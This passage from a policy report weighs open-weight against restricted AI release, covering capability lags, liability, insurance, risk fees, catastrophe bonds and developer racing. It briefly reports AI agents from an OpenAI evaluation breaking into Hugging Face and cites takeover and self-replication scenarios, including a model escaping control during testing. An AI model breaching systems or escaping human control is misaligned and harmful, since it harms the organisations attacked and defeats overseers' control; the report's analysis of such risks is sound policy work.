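| Open weights with default safeguards | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defender-first window | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | 6.8% | 10.6% |

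With narrower ranges, controlled access wins only 7.7% of the combinations. Its share more than quadruples between the narrowest and widest ranges. Commey warns that these shares are not probabilities, so a policy that wins 44% of the combinations does not have a 44% chance of being right.

The simulation is more useful for identifying which inputs matter. Controlled access comes out ahead 2.5% of the time in the quarter of combinations with the least opportunistic misuse and 38.2% in the quarter with the most. Its share falls from 31.5% to 6.5% as the benefits of openness increase. It falls less, from 25.3% to 12.9%, as adversaries find substitutes faster. A correct argument about whom restriction delays can therefore have little effect on whether controlled access is the better choice.

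In a separate test, Commey allowed for the time it takes to put published weights to use. At the baseline values, immediate release with safeguards beats the window only if defenders start using the model effectively before sophisticated adversaries do.

### What a reversible decision is worth

Commey treats the irreversibility of open weights as a fixed loss. But part of the value of a reversible decision comes from what a developer might learn while it can still change its mind.

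Suppose a developer thinks there is an 80% chance that its model is benign, in which case open weights would bring a net benefit of $2 million a year. There is a 20% chance that the model is dangerous and open weights would do $6 million of net harm a year. Hosted access has half the effect in either case. Over five years, without discounting, the plans compare as follows:

| Plan | If benign | If dangerous | Expected result |
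|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | $10 million | −$30 million | $2 million |
| Host for a year, then publish if benign or withdraw if dangerous | $9 million | −$3 million | $6.6 million |
| Host for a year, learn nothing, then publish | $9 million | −$27 million | $1.8 million |

Waiting a year is worth $4.6 million if the developer learns in that time whether the model is dangerous, but loses $200,000 if the developer learns nothing. It also loses $200,000 if the developer learns the truth but a rival publishes an equivalent model at the end of the year, because withdrawing the original no longer prevents the harm. A reversible decision is therefore valuable only if the developer monitors use, is willing to withdraw the model, and has time to act before a substitute appears.

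### The benefits of open weights

Open weights also benefit users because the developer gives up control of the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, lists several benefits. Users can run an open-weight model without sending data to its developer, adapt it to their own tasks, and rely on it without worrying that the developer will change or discontinue it. Some safety research also requires access to the weights.

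Estimates of the economic value of these benefits are indirect. Özcan and colleagues cite a European Commission study's estimate that open science is worth €65 billion to €95 billion a year to the EU, and another study's projection that open-source software will add about 2.2% to national economies in the long run. Neither figure is for open-weight AI. Deciding whether to release weights also requires estimating the benefit they add over hosted access to the same model, which is smaller than the total benefit of having the model.

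Open weights can help defenders when the safeguards on hosted models block their work. In July 2026, AI agents from an internal OpenAI evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models. Hugging Face tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial hosted models, but Commey reports that their safeguards blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands. The company finished the analysis on its own servers with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. This case doesn't establish how often defenders face this problem. Commey also suggests remedies that don't require publishing weights, such as an emergency mode for identified responders or a private copy of the model for a vetted organisation.

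The incident has not settled whether open models help attackers or defenders more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI considers this overstated, because a ransomware group can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. In Commey's terms, they disagree about how quickly each side turns access into results.

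### Expected deaths against safety research

The forum essay *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?* applies a different cost-benefit argument to biological weapons. It estimates that releasing open-weight models that could significantly help amateurs make such weapons would cause about 100,000 expected deaths a year, compared with a world in which no such open models exist and closed models have good safeguards.

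Most of these deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which the essay says killed about 30 million people. The essay puts the increase in that chance at "somewhat more than 0.1% per year". An increase of exactly 0.1% would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 deaths would require an increase of about 0.33%, or pandemics that are on average much worse than COVID-19. The essay stresses that the distribution has a long tail and that its estimate is very uncertain. Its estimate of 100,000 deaths is ten times GovAI's figure of 10,000 for a related scenario.

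The essay values each life at $1 million to $10 million, which puts the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. To offset this, open weights would have to raise world output by about 0.1% to 1% compared with a closed release of the same models. The author doubts that the ordinary benefits are that large, but concludes that release is probably beneficial overall because it might reduce the greater danger of AI systems escaping human control. Open weights let outside researchers study and modify a model freely, and they make the public more aware of what AI can do. The author thinks both would help prevent such an escape. The essay puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 30%, and expected deaths from takeover and other causes at perhaps 20% of humanity.

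On these figures, the benefit needed is tiny. Twenty percent of eight billion people is 1.6 billion expected deaths. If open models caused 100,000 deaths a year for five years, they would have to reduce the larger risk by only

500,000 / 1.6 billion ≈ 0.03%

of its size to break even. This makes the argument powerful and also very hard to check, since nobody can measure such a small change in a risk that is itself a guess. Even its direction is uncertain. The essay acknowledges that open weights could also help outsiders build more capable AI, which would probably increase the danger. Someone who puts the risk of takeover much lower, or expects companies and governments to handle it well, would reach the opposite conclusion.

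The estimate of deaths depends on a model being able to help amateurs in practice. The author, writing shortly after the release of Claude Opus 4 in 2025, thought there was perhaps a 35% chance that OpenAI's o3 could do so if people used it as effectively as possible. Active Site's later laboratory trial found no significant advantage for novices with access to o3 and similar models. This suggests that the AI of mid-2025 was below the level the essay describes, though later models may have reached it.

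The essay does not campaign for such releases, nor does it ask people worried about AI takeover to campaign against them. The case for release would weaken if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models, because open weights would then add less. Release would probably become harmful once models could speed up progress in AI algorithms by about 50%, copy themselves and survive without human help, or greatly accelerate the development of new biological weapons. The essay recommends removing dangerous virology data from training, which at a guess might cut the risk by a factor of two or three. It also recommends much stricter screening of DNA orders, which in its view could remove most of the risk at the lower level of ability.

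### How far open models trail closed ones

Open-weight models are the easiest substitutes to observe, and several organisations have measured how long the best ones take to match closed models. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports a measurement by CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and The Decoder reports one by Lyptus Research.

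| Measured by | What the tests covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | An index of many benchmarks | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Separate cyber tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Attacks on simulated networks | Just under 7 months for the best open model |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Offensive cyber tasks | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | An index of cyber ability | 6 to 7 months |
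| CAISI, April 2026 | Overall ability of DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |

The measured lag depends partly on what counts as catching up. For its four-month figure, Epoch AI treats an open model as having caught up unless the closed one is significantly better. If the open model must score higher, the lag is six months. The trend is also unclear. AISI found that the lag in cyber ability had narrowed from a range of 6 to 10 months in 2025, while on Epoch AI's general index the lag has widened slightly from an earlier average of three months.

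These figures probably understate the gap in ability. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers optimise more for public ones, and that companies don't always release their best closed models. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, which would make them look slightly weaker than they are.

A past lag also can't show how soon open models will match a sudden advance. In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that progress in open models had made the debate about restricting Mythos Preview irrelevant. Later tests suggest this was premature. In July, AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, depending on the test. Both Claude models are weaker than Mythos Preview. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*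 (2026) found that Kimi K3, another Chinese model due for open release that month, was significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the newest closed models.

If lags of four to eight months are treated as average waiting times, they imply rates of 1.5 to 3 a year, well above Commey's 0.95 for adversaries. A higher rate for adversaries alone would seem to strengthen the case for release, but an open model is also available to defenders and opportunists. Commey assumes that each group finds substitutes independently, which rules out a single event that supplies all of them. Suppose open models give everyone a substitute at a rate of 2 a year, and theft and similar routes add 0.25 for sophisticated adversaries only. After one year, a release adds 0.11 of a unit for those adversaries and 0.14 for everyone else, including opportunists. By then, restriction no longer disadvantages defenders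 by much, but it also does little to keep a comparable model from opportunists. The choice between release and restriction therefore mostly affects the harm done and the repairs made in the first several months.

This conclusion depends on other developers continuing to publish their weights, which Meta and the Chinese company Alibaba no longer do for every model. It also assumes that everyone who can download a model can run it. Kimi K3's developer recommends at least 64 specialised processors, which a state could obtain far more easily than a volunteer. Running costs also vary widely. AISI estimates that, at advertised prices, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though DeepSeek V4 Pro got less far in the attack.

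Measured lags also leave out theft and distillation, which could give some adversaries a substitute sooner. They exclude the time between obtaining a model and carrying out an attack or installing a patch. Commey's rates describe when particular groups can first use a substitute effectively, and nobody has yet collected those dates.

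## Making developers bear the cost of harm

Comparing restricted access with open weights can show which form of release would be best for society, but the developer makes the choice and has its own profit to consider. As in Commey's formula U = π − χJ, it subtracts from that profit only the share χ of the harm that it has to pay for. Suppose, as an invented example, that a developer can release a model in three ways, with these yearly results:

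| Form of release | Developer's profit | Users' gains beyond what they pay | Harm | Net benefit to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted access | $20 million | $10 million | $5 million | $25 million |
| Public hosted access | $60 million | $40 million | $100 million | $0 |
| Open weights | $70 million | $60 million | $200 million | −$70 million |

Society does best if the developer offers only trusted access. But a developer that pays for 5% of the harm earns the most by releasing open weights, which leaves it $60 million after paying its share. If it pays for 25%, it earns the most from public hosted access, which leaves it $35 million. Trusted access becomes the most profitable choice only when the developer's share rises above 42%.

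Making the developer pay for harm can't correct the opposite mistake of restricting a model that would benefit society if released openly. Commey points out that a laboratory has private reasons to restrict access, because doing so protects its subscription revenue, its data about users and their dependence on its service.

### Companies that cannot pay

Liability law raises χ by letting victims sue for their losses. Under a negligence rule, a developer pays only if it took too little care. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) says that in practice courts judge this largely by what the rest of the industry does. A developer that is no more careless than its competitors may therefore owe nothing. Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. Under either rule, victims have to show that the model caused the harm, which would be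 difficult if many AI systems from different companies had contributed to it.

A company also can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a developer with $10 billion in assets has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, and safeguards costing $300 million a year would halve that chance. The safeguards would prevent $500 million of expected harm a year, so society would be better off with them. But the developer can lose at most $10 billion, so the safeguards would reduce its own expected losses by only $50 million a year, less than they cost. It is judgment-proof for the other $90 billion, and its χ for this disaster can't exceed 10%, however strict the law is. Studies of environmental liability that Trout reviews found strong evidence of this effect in real companies.

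Trout asked whether AI developers could pay $20 billion, which he estimated is the most that any company can insure commercially. He concluded that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could, and that many startups could not. He found OpenAI and Anthropic harder to judge, because it was unclear whether investors would give them more money after a disaster. His figures date from 2025, when investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion and Anthropic at about $60 billion, and both companies have grown since.

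He had thought judgment-proofness was the industry's main problem, and was surprised to find that other pressures, such as the race for customers, probably matter more. To test this intuition, he asks whether the heads of OpenAI and xAI would behave differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents, and guesses that they would not.

A test at $20 billion shows what insurance could add, but a model could do far more than $20 billion of harm. GovAI's estimates for bioterrorism imply about two million deaths per epidemic. At $1 million to $10 million per life, the damage would be $2 trillion to $20 trillion, and no developer could pay most of that.

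### Punitive damages for smaller harms

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed making developers pay for uninsurable disasters through lawsuits over lesser harms. As *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) summarises the idea, when a model causes a harm correlated with such a disaster, the court would add punitive damages to reflect the disaster that might have happened.

For a developer to pay the full expected harm in this way, the damages for each smaller incident would have to be

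D = p × H / q

where p is the yearly chance of the disaster, H the harm it would do and q the yearly chance of the smaller incident. If p is one in 10,000 and H is $10 trillion, the expected harm is $1 billion a year. If related incidents happen every other year on average, damages of $2 billion each would cover it. If they happen once a century, the damages would have to be $100 billion, and most developers would be judgment-proof again. The proposal can therefore work only for disasters that announce themselves through much more frequent small incidents.

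Trout raises four objections. Such an award would be unprecedented and might violate the US Constitution's guarantee of due process. Suitable smaller harms might be hard to find. Courts would estimate the correlation inconsistently and without much of the available information. Because the resulting signal would be so noisy, a developer might get more protection from good lawyers than from safety work. Trout is arguing for a rival scheme, but the objection about courts' estimates is hard to answer. In the example, a jury that put p ten times too high would award $20 billion instead of $2 billion.

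### Testing before release

Testing can make liability more effective when a developer has limited assets. Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and releasing it would cause $10 billion of harm if it is dangerous and none otherwise. The release would earn the developer $500 million and give users another $200 million in benefits. The expected harm of $1 billion exceeds the total benefit of $700 million, so releasing the model untested would be worse for society than holding it back. A $20 million test would show whether the model is dangerous. The developer is liable for all the harm, but can lose no more than its assets.

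| Developer's assets | Expected gain if it releases without testing | Expected gain if it tests first | What it does with a model that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 million | $460 million | $440 million | Releases it anyway |
| $600 million | $440 million | $430 million | Withholds it |
| $2 billion | $300 million | $430 million | Withholds it |

The developer with $2 billion tests the model without being told to. The developer with $600 million gains slightly more by not testing, so it tests only if the law requires it. If the test then shows that the model is dangerous, it withholds the model voluntarily. In both cases, testing turns an expected loss to society of $300 million into an expected gain of $610 million. The developer with $400 million releases the model whatever the test shows, because its profit exceeds everything it could lose. A regulator could stop it only with the power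 to block the release.

A testing requirement without liability would change none of these decisions, because each developer could release a model that failed its tests and keep the $500 million. Liability alone would change only the richest developer's decision.

The combination also depends on how well the test detects dangerous models. If the test misses half of them, 5.3% of the models that pass are dangerous, and the expected harm from releasing a model that passes is $526 million, less than the $700 million benefit. If it misses 80%, the expected harm rises to $816 million, and society would be better off without the release. Evidence from benchmarks and laboratory trials gives little reason to assume that current tests would catch enough of the models that could cause the worst disasters.

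A negligence rule can discourage testing, because a worrying result may later be used as evidence against the developer. Trout cites research finding that cyber insurers hired lawyers who helped clients keep damaging information hidden. Requiring developers to send test results directly to a regulator would make those results harder to hide.

### Insurance and the nuclear precedent

Insurance replaces an uncertain future loss with a yearly premium. If insurers charge safer developers less, developers have a reason to guard against even losses larger than their own assets. A judgment-proof company has little reason to insure against a loss it would never pay, so the law has to require coverage.

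*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes such a law for AI, modeled on American nuclear liability law. Developers of the most advanced AI models would be strictly liable for events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Nobody else would be liable for these events, which would reduce litigation and let insurers commit all their capacity to covering the developers. The law would cap the developers' liability and require them to carry insurance.

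The nuclear industry's insurers help monitor safety as well as paying claims. American Nuclear Insurers, which has a monopoly on the liability cover that plants must carry, employs nuclear engineers to inspect plants and adjusts each plant's premium according to what they find. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by its policyholders, requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects plants and spreads good practice. The institute once got a company's chief executive and chief operating officer dismissed by sending the company's board and the federal regulator warnings that the two executives had ignored.

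Still, American Nuclear Insurers already covered the Three Mile Island plant when it had its accident in 1979, and the industry founded its mutual insurer and its inspection body only afterwards. Since 1975, federal law had made plant operators share the cost of any very large accident, but this had not led them to police one another. A regulator could also take away their licences, so it is hard to tell how much of the later improvement came from insurance.

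The comparison with AI is also weaker for open-weight models. An insurer can inspect a reactor every year and raise the premium if its condition gets worse. It can do the same for a hosted model, but it can't inspect the copies of an open-weight model or make their users adopt new safeguards. It would have to charge at release for everything people might do with the model later.

Compulsory insurance can give a developer more reason to adopt safeguards, but it may not be enough. Suppose the developer with $10 billion in assets and a 1% yearly chance of causing $100 billion of damage had to carry $20 billion of insurance, at a premium equal to the expected payout. Safeguards that halved the chance of disaster would cut its premium by $100 million a year and the expected loss of its own assets by $50 million. The total gain of $150 million is three times what it would be without insurance,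 but still less than the safeguards' $300 million cost. Trout suggests that raising the cap on liability far above about $200 billion would bring little extra care. If insurers can supply only a tenth of that amount, insurance would leave most of the gap to the government.

### When insurers reduce risk

Insurance can also make policyholders less careful, since someone else pays for their accidents. Economists call this moral hazard. An insurer reduces harm overall only if its inspections, conditions and prices more than offset this effect. Trout's 2025 article collects evidence from many industries on when insurance reduces harm. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance but did not fund the research.

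| What helps | Why | Evidence from other industries |
|---|---|---|
| Losses are rare and very large | The insurer can't afford to wait for claims before studying the risk | Insurance appears to reduce oil spills and leaks from storage tanks, but sometimes increases frequent minor pollution |
| The insurer is a specialist or a mutual | It knows the industry well, and members watch one another | Nuclear power and large law firms |
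| Few insurers compete | An insurer that pays for safety research keeps more of the benefit | Monopoly insurers spend more on preventing losses, as a study of Swiss building insurance found |
| Liability is clear and strict | Reducing harm pays better than avoiding lawsuits | Mainly theory, supported by failures in cyber and employment insurance |

Trout uses these findings to compare two possible laws. The first would make many companies insure a wide range of AI harms up to about $100 million each. He expects insurers to compete on price, collect data on claims and do little to prevent accidents. The second would apply only to a few leading developers and only to catastrophes. It would require much more cover and encourage the developers to form a mutual or use a single specialised insurer. It would also bar pure captives, which are insurers that a company owns to cover itself. Trout prefers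 the second law, but his case for it rests on theory and analogy with other industries, because no country has tried it for AI.

His argument is also strongest for accidents, such as a model escaping control during testing and committing crimes. He expects insurers to find it much harder to reduce losses from deliberate misuse, because criminals adapt their methods to defences. Most numerical estimates of the harm from releasing a model concern misuse, from ransomware to engineered epidemics, so insurance may do least to reduce the harms that researchers have put the most effort into quantifying.

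Under a negligence rule, a monopoly insurer could also have an incentive to keep safety standards low. If courts compare each developer with the rest of the industry, the insurer can limit its payouts by making sure that every developer meets the same low standard. Strict liability removes this incentive because the insurer pays for the harm even when the developer has met the standard.

### What insurers offer in 2026

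*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes a market far from either of these laws. Most insured AI risk is "silent", meaning it falls under cyber, professional or general liability policies that neither mention AI nor price it in. Insurers have begun to exclude AI from these policies, and AI-specific cover is new and inconsistent.

In late 2025, startups such as Armilla AI, Testudo and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company sold such cover, as did established insurers such as Chubb and Munich Re. According to Trout, their products covered small and medium-sized accidents affecting customers. Ordinary business policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. They also limit the payment for any one error. If a policy pays at most $5 million per claim and one data breach leads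 to 50 lawsuits, the insurer pays at most $5 million in total. Developers can therefore probably insure against a chatbot's bad advice, but not against most of the disasters they should consider when deciding whether to release a model.

Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer businesses cover worth billions of dollars for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) by 2030, if they share data and agree on standards. The authors also propose new arrangements for the largest disasters, including a mutual insurer for leading developers and government support. Several of the authors work for insurers or brokers that would gain from a larger market, so the 2030 date may be optimistic.

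Insurers are reluctant to cover AI partly because they lack data on past claims and partly because many losses could occur at once. Three companies provide the models behind more than 80% of business deployments, so a single fault could affect thousands of policyholders on the same day. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies of $10 million, each with a 1% yearly chance of a claim, and has $500 million to pay claims. If the claims are independent, it can expect about $100 million in claims a year and could almost certainly pay them, but a single fault that triggered every policy would leave it owing $10 billion.

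| How claims arise | Expected claims per year | Typical variation | Worst realistic year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | $100 million | About $31 million | About $200 million |
| All together or not at all | $100 million | About $995 million | $10 billion |

The insurer is safe if claims are independent, but if they all arise together, it goes bankrupt about once a century and leaves its customers unpaid when they need the money. It could protect itself by selling no more than 50 policies, excluding faults in the underlying models, or charging enough to build much larger reserves.

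For catastrophic AI risks, Trout expects insurers to refuse cover, to add so many exclusions that the policy covers little, or to charge more than 10% of the sum insured each year. Cyber insurance typically costs 0.05% to 0.5%. At 10%, cover of $20 billion would cost $2 billion a year, ten times the expected loss if the chance of disaster is 1%. Such a premium would work mostly as a tax on being an AI developer. It would reward safety only to the extent that insurers could identify safer developers and charge them less.

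Governments have had to intervene in insurance markets before. Nuclear plants could not get insurance in the industry's early days, and affordable terrorism cover disappeared after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In both cases, insurers studied the risk seriously once the government pushed them to cover it. They have done much worse with risks nobody had thought of, such as the long business closures of the COVID-19 pandemic.

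### Government fees and the Bayesian Truth Serum

If private insurers can't cover a disaster, the government can charge developers for the risk. In the scheme Trout proposed in 2024, a developer would pay a compulsory fee for every training run above a certain size, and the government would cover the developer's liability for uninsurable disasters. A government agency would put a value on the harm from each type of disaster, and experts, including the developers, would estimate the probabilities in a regular survey. Under the simplest pricing rule, a one in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster would mean a fee of $100 million.

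The US government once charged nuclear operators a similar fee, but it depended only on a plant's maximum power. Once a plant was built, operators couldn't lower the fee by running it more safely. Trout's fee could repeat this mistake, because he recommends basing it on computing power, adjusted for better algorithms. A developer would then pay the same for trusted access as for open weights. For the fee to affect release decisions, the surveyed experts would have to estimate the risk of each form of release separately. If they put the chance of the $1 trillion disaster at one in 100,000 with trusted access and two in 10,000 with open weights, publishing the weights would raise the fee from $10 million to $200 million.

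Nobody can check a survey answer about a disaster that may never happen. Trout therefore suggests paying respondents by a method known as the Bayesian Truth Serum, which scores answers without knowing the truth. Each person answers the question and also predicts how others will answer it. An answer earns a high score if it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

score = ln(actual share giving the answer / predicted share)

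Suppose a survey asks whether the chance of a certain disaster is above one in 1,000. Respondents predict on average that 25% will say yes, but 40% do. Each yes earns ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47, and each no earns ln(0.60/0.75) = −0.22. (The full method also rewards accurate predictions of other people's answers.)

The method rewards honesty because people treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. An expert who privately believes the risk is high has probably seen something that other experts have seen too, and so expects "yes" to be more common than the average prediction. If enough others answer honestly, each expert maximises their expected score by doing the same. But if all the experts rely on the same mistaken argument, the method rewards them for honest answers that are wrong.

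Developers also have a reason to lie, because a low estimate reduces their fee. Trout suggests making the survey payments very large, or leaving a developer's own answer out when calculating its fee. He would also have independent experts greatly outnumber developers, fine companies that collude, reward whistleblowers, and stop participants from running their own surveys of the experts beforehand.

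Outnumbering the developers with outside experts has a drawback, because the developers may be the only ones who know how dangerous their models are. Suppose five developers know that the chance of a $100 billion disaster is 0.4%, while 95 outside experts estimate 0.1%. The correct fee is 0.4% of $100 billion, or $400 million.

| Weight given to the answers | Fee if the developers are honest | Fee if all five answer zero |
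|---|---|---|
| Every respondent counts equally | $115 million | $95 million |
| The five developers together count for half | $250 million | $50 million |

With equal weights, neither collusion nor the developers' knowledge changes the fee much, and the fee is far too low whether or not they collude. Giving the developers more weight brings the fee closer to the correct one if they are honest, but lets them cut it by 80% if they collude.

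Leaving out a developer's own answer removes its individual reason to understate the risk. It can even give the developer a reason to overstate the risk, because a high estimate raises competitors' fees. The five would still gain as a group if they all gave low answers. Since they would answer similar questions at every survey, they could learn to do this without an agreement that anyone could detect or fine. The method might get honest estimates from a large group of independent experts, but it probably would not work if a few informed companies colluded, unless the survey payments exceeded what they saved on fees. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

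Trout would spend part of the fees on safety research through quadratic financing, which adds more public money to projects that many contributors support. A project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If four developers each give $1 million, it receives (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)² = $16 million, of which the government pays $12 million. If one developer gives $4 million, the government adds nothing. The rule favours research that helps the whole industry, but it also rewards a company that splits its contribution among false names.

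A government can run out of money too. It could not pay out after a disaster large enough to destroy the state or kill everyone, so for those disasters the fee works only as a tax on risk. That tax could be enough to change a developer's decision if the estimates behind it are reasonable.

### What the price of a catastrophe bond could reveal

Catastrophe bonds pass the risk of a disaster to investors, who receive extra interest each year but lose some or all of their money if a specified event happens. Insurers already use these bonds for natural disasters. Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, suggest that large AI incidents might create a market for AI catastrophe bonds, which could spread losses widely and pay out quickly after a disaster.

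Because the bonds would have a market price, they could also reveal what investors think of a developer's risk. Suppose a developer's bond pays 6.2 percentage points more than a safe investment, and investors lose everything they put in if the disaster happens. If they wanted only to break even on average, the price would imply a 6.2% yearly chance of disaster. But investors usually want extra compensation for uncertainty. Moreira Tomei and colleagues value a risky investment as

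risk-adjusted value = expected return − λσ

where σ is the standard deviation of the return and λ measures how much the investor dislikes risk. With a 2% chance of disaster, σ is about 14%. If λ is 0.3, investors need 2 points to cover the expected loss and 4.2 for the uncertainty, which again makes 6.2. The same price is therefore compatible with a 2% risk and a 6.2% risk.

A change in the price could be more informative. If the extra interest rose from 6.2 to 9 points on the day a developer announced it would publish a model's weights, and the extra interest on other catastrophe bonds stayed the same, investors would presumably have decided the release was dangerous. A developer that had to issue new bonds would then pay the higher interest itself.

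However, investors can only judge risks they know about. Moreira Tomei and colleagues point out that AI systems' weaknesses are hard to assess because the systems are opaque, and that one failure could spread across many industries that use the same model. The developer's employees have the best information, but the developer gains from a low estimate of the risk. Unless the developer publishes its test results or lets outsiders examine the model, the price would mostly reflect the developer's reputation and market sentiment.

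The contract also needs a trigger that everyone can verify. An earthquake bond can use the measured strength of the earthquake, but investigators might argue for years about whether an AI model had caused an epidemic. A trigger such as a service being offline for a certain number of hours would be easier to verify but might not match the actual losses. Moreira Tomei and colleagues illustrate this mismatch with the 2024 CrowdStrike incident, in which a faulty software update disabled computers around the world.

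Even with a perfect trigger, the bond's price would not reflect how severe the worst outcomes could be. Investors in a $500 million bond lose $500 million whether the disaster costs $1 billion or $1 trillion, so the price doesn't show which is more likely. The price would also leave out the risk of human extinction, because no investor would be alive to suffer the loss.

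## Competition between developers, and rewards for safe release

Liability, insurance and fees change what a single developer pays for harm. But a developer that expects to pay may still release a model early if it thinks a rival is about to release one. Even when every developer wants to be careful, the chance that at least one misjudges a danger grows with the number of developers.

### Racing to release

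*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models two companies racing to bring a new AI capability to market. Each can develop it safely or skip the safety work. In one case, skipping makes a company 1.5 times as fast but brings a 60% chance of a disaster that wipes out its gains.

Let 1 be the value of winning the market at the safe speed. If both companies are safe, each wins half the time and expects 0.5. A company that skips safety against a safe rival always wins, and wins sooner, but keeps the prize only 40% of the time, so it expects 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. If both skip safety, each expects half of that. Leaving out the cost of safety work, which is small in this model, a company's expected gains are:

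| | Rival is safe | Rival skips safety |
|---|---|---|
| Company is safe | 0.5 | 0 |
| Company skips safety | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The two companies face a prisoner's dilemma. Each gains more by skipping safety, whatever the other does, so both end up with 0.3 instead of the 0.5 they would each get if both were careful.

If skipping safety makes a company s times as fast, the two companies together do better by being safe when the chance of disaster is above 1 − 1/s. But companies that imitate their more successful peers become safe only when that chance is above 1 − 1/(3s). If s is 1.5, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Bova and his co-authors call the range between them the "dilemma zone".

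The limits are so high because a disaster in this version of the model harms only the developer that causes it. If the public is harmed too, caution is best for society at a much lower risk, but the developers' incentives stay the same. Losing a race is also usually less bad than in the model, because real developers keep some customers when a rival releases first. They therefore give up less by being cautious than the zero in the table implies.

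### The unilateralist's curse

A dangerous release can also happen without a race. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, consider a group in which every member wants to do what is best for everyone and any member can act alone. If they judge the action independently, the most optimistic member decides for the whole group. Publishing a model's weights fits this description well, because a single developer can do it.

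Suppose five developers each have a model that is too dangerous to release, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging its model safe. If their errors are independent, the chance of at least one release is

1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%

The errors probably aren't independent, since developers use many of the same tests. If all five relied only on the same test, they would all be wrong together, and the chance would stay at 10%. If half of each developer's 10% came from a shared test, the chance would be 27.5%.

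Developers could counter the curse by being stricter than their own estimates suggest. If a release would do $128 million of net harm and each developer's estimate has a typical error of $100 million, a developer that releases whenever its estimate is above zero has the 10% chance of wrongly releasing. Each developer would have to wait for an estimated net benefit of at least $76 million to bring the group's chance back down to 10%. This would prevent few good releases. If the release would instead bring $128 million of net benefit, at least one of the five would still go ahead 99.8% of the time.

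A majority vote would work better still. If the developers' errors were independent, three of five would make the same mistake less than 1% of the time. Requiring all five to agree to a release would be a poor rule, because the most pessimistic developer would then decide. If each had a 10% chance of wrongly judging a safe model dangerous, the group would block a safe release 41% of the time.

Bostrom and his co-authors recommend a "principle of conformity", under which each member of a group gives weight to what the others would decide instead of acting on its own judgement alone. This helps only if developers know what their rivals have concluded and are willing to forgo the profit from releasing a model first. Developers in a race may be unwilling to do so.

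### How company policies respond to rivals

Developers now take rivals into account in their safety policies. Anterola and colleagues quote Google DeepMind's statement that its framework will protect society effectively "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". OpenAI and Anthropic go further by making some of their safeguards depend on what other developers do.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains a clause on marginal risk. It applies when another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI reasons that such a release would raise the baseline risk and limit how much its own safeguards could achieve. It may then lower its requirements, but only after rigorously confirming what has happened, and only if it:

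- judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- publicly acknowledges the change;
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism. The conditions prevent two companies with the same clause from repeatedly lowering their safeguards in response to each other, since neither could go below the other. But they let the least careful developer set the level for everyone else. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 95% of attempted misuse and a rival's stopped 50%, OpenAI could lower its own to 51%, provided it judged that people would otherwise use the rival's model. OpenAI makes that judgement itself. An internal advisory group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees them.

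In its original policy, adopted in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It dropped this promise in February 2026. An executive told TIME, as quoted by Semafor, that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

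Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that the overall risk depends on every developer, so if one paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research on advanced models. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

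The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the two can differ widely. For models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological weapons, Anthropic recommends safeguards that even well-funded attackers could not reliably bypass. Under its own plan, it promises only protections at least as strong as those it already uses for less capable models, applied to more kinds of request, along with policy advice to governments. It also commits to following the recommendations where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

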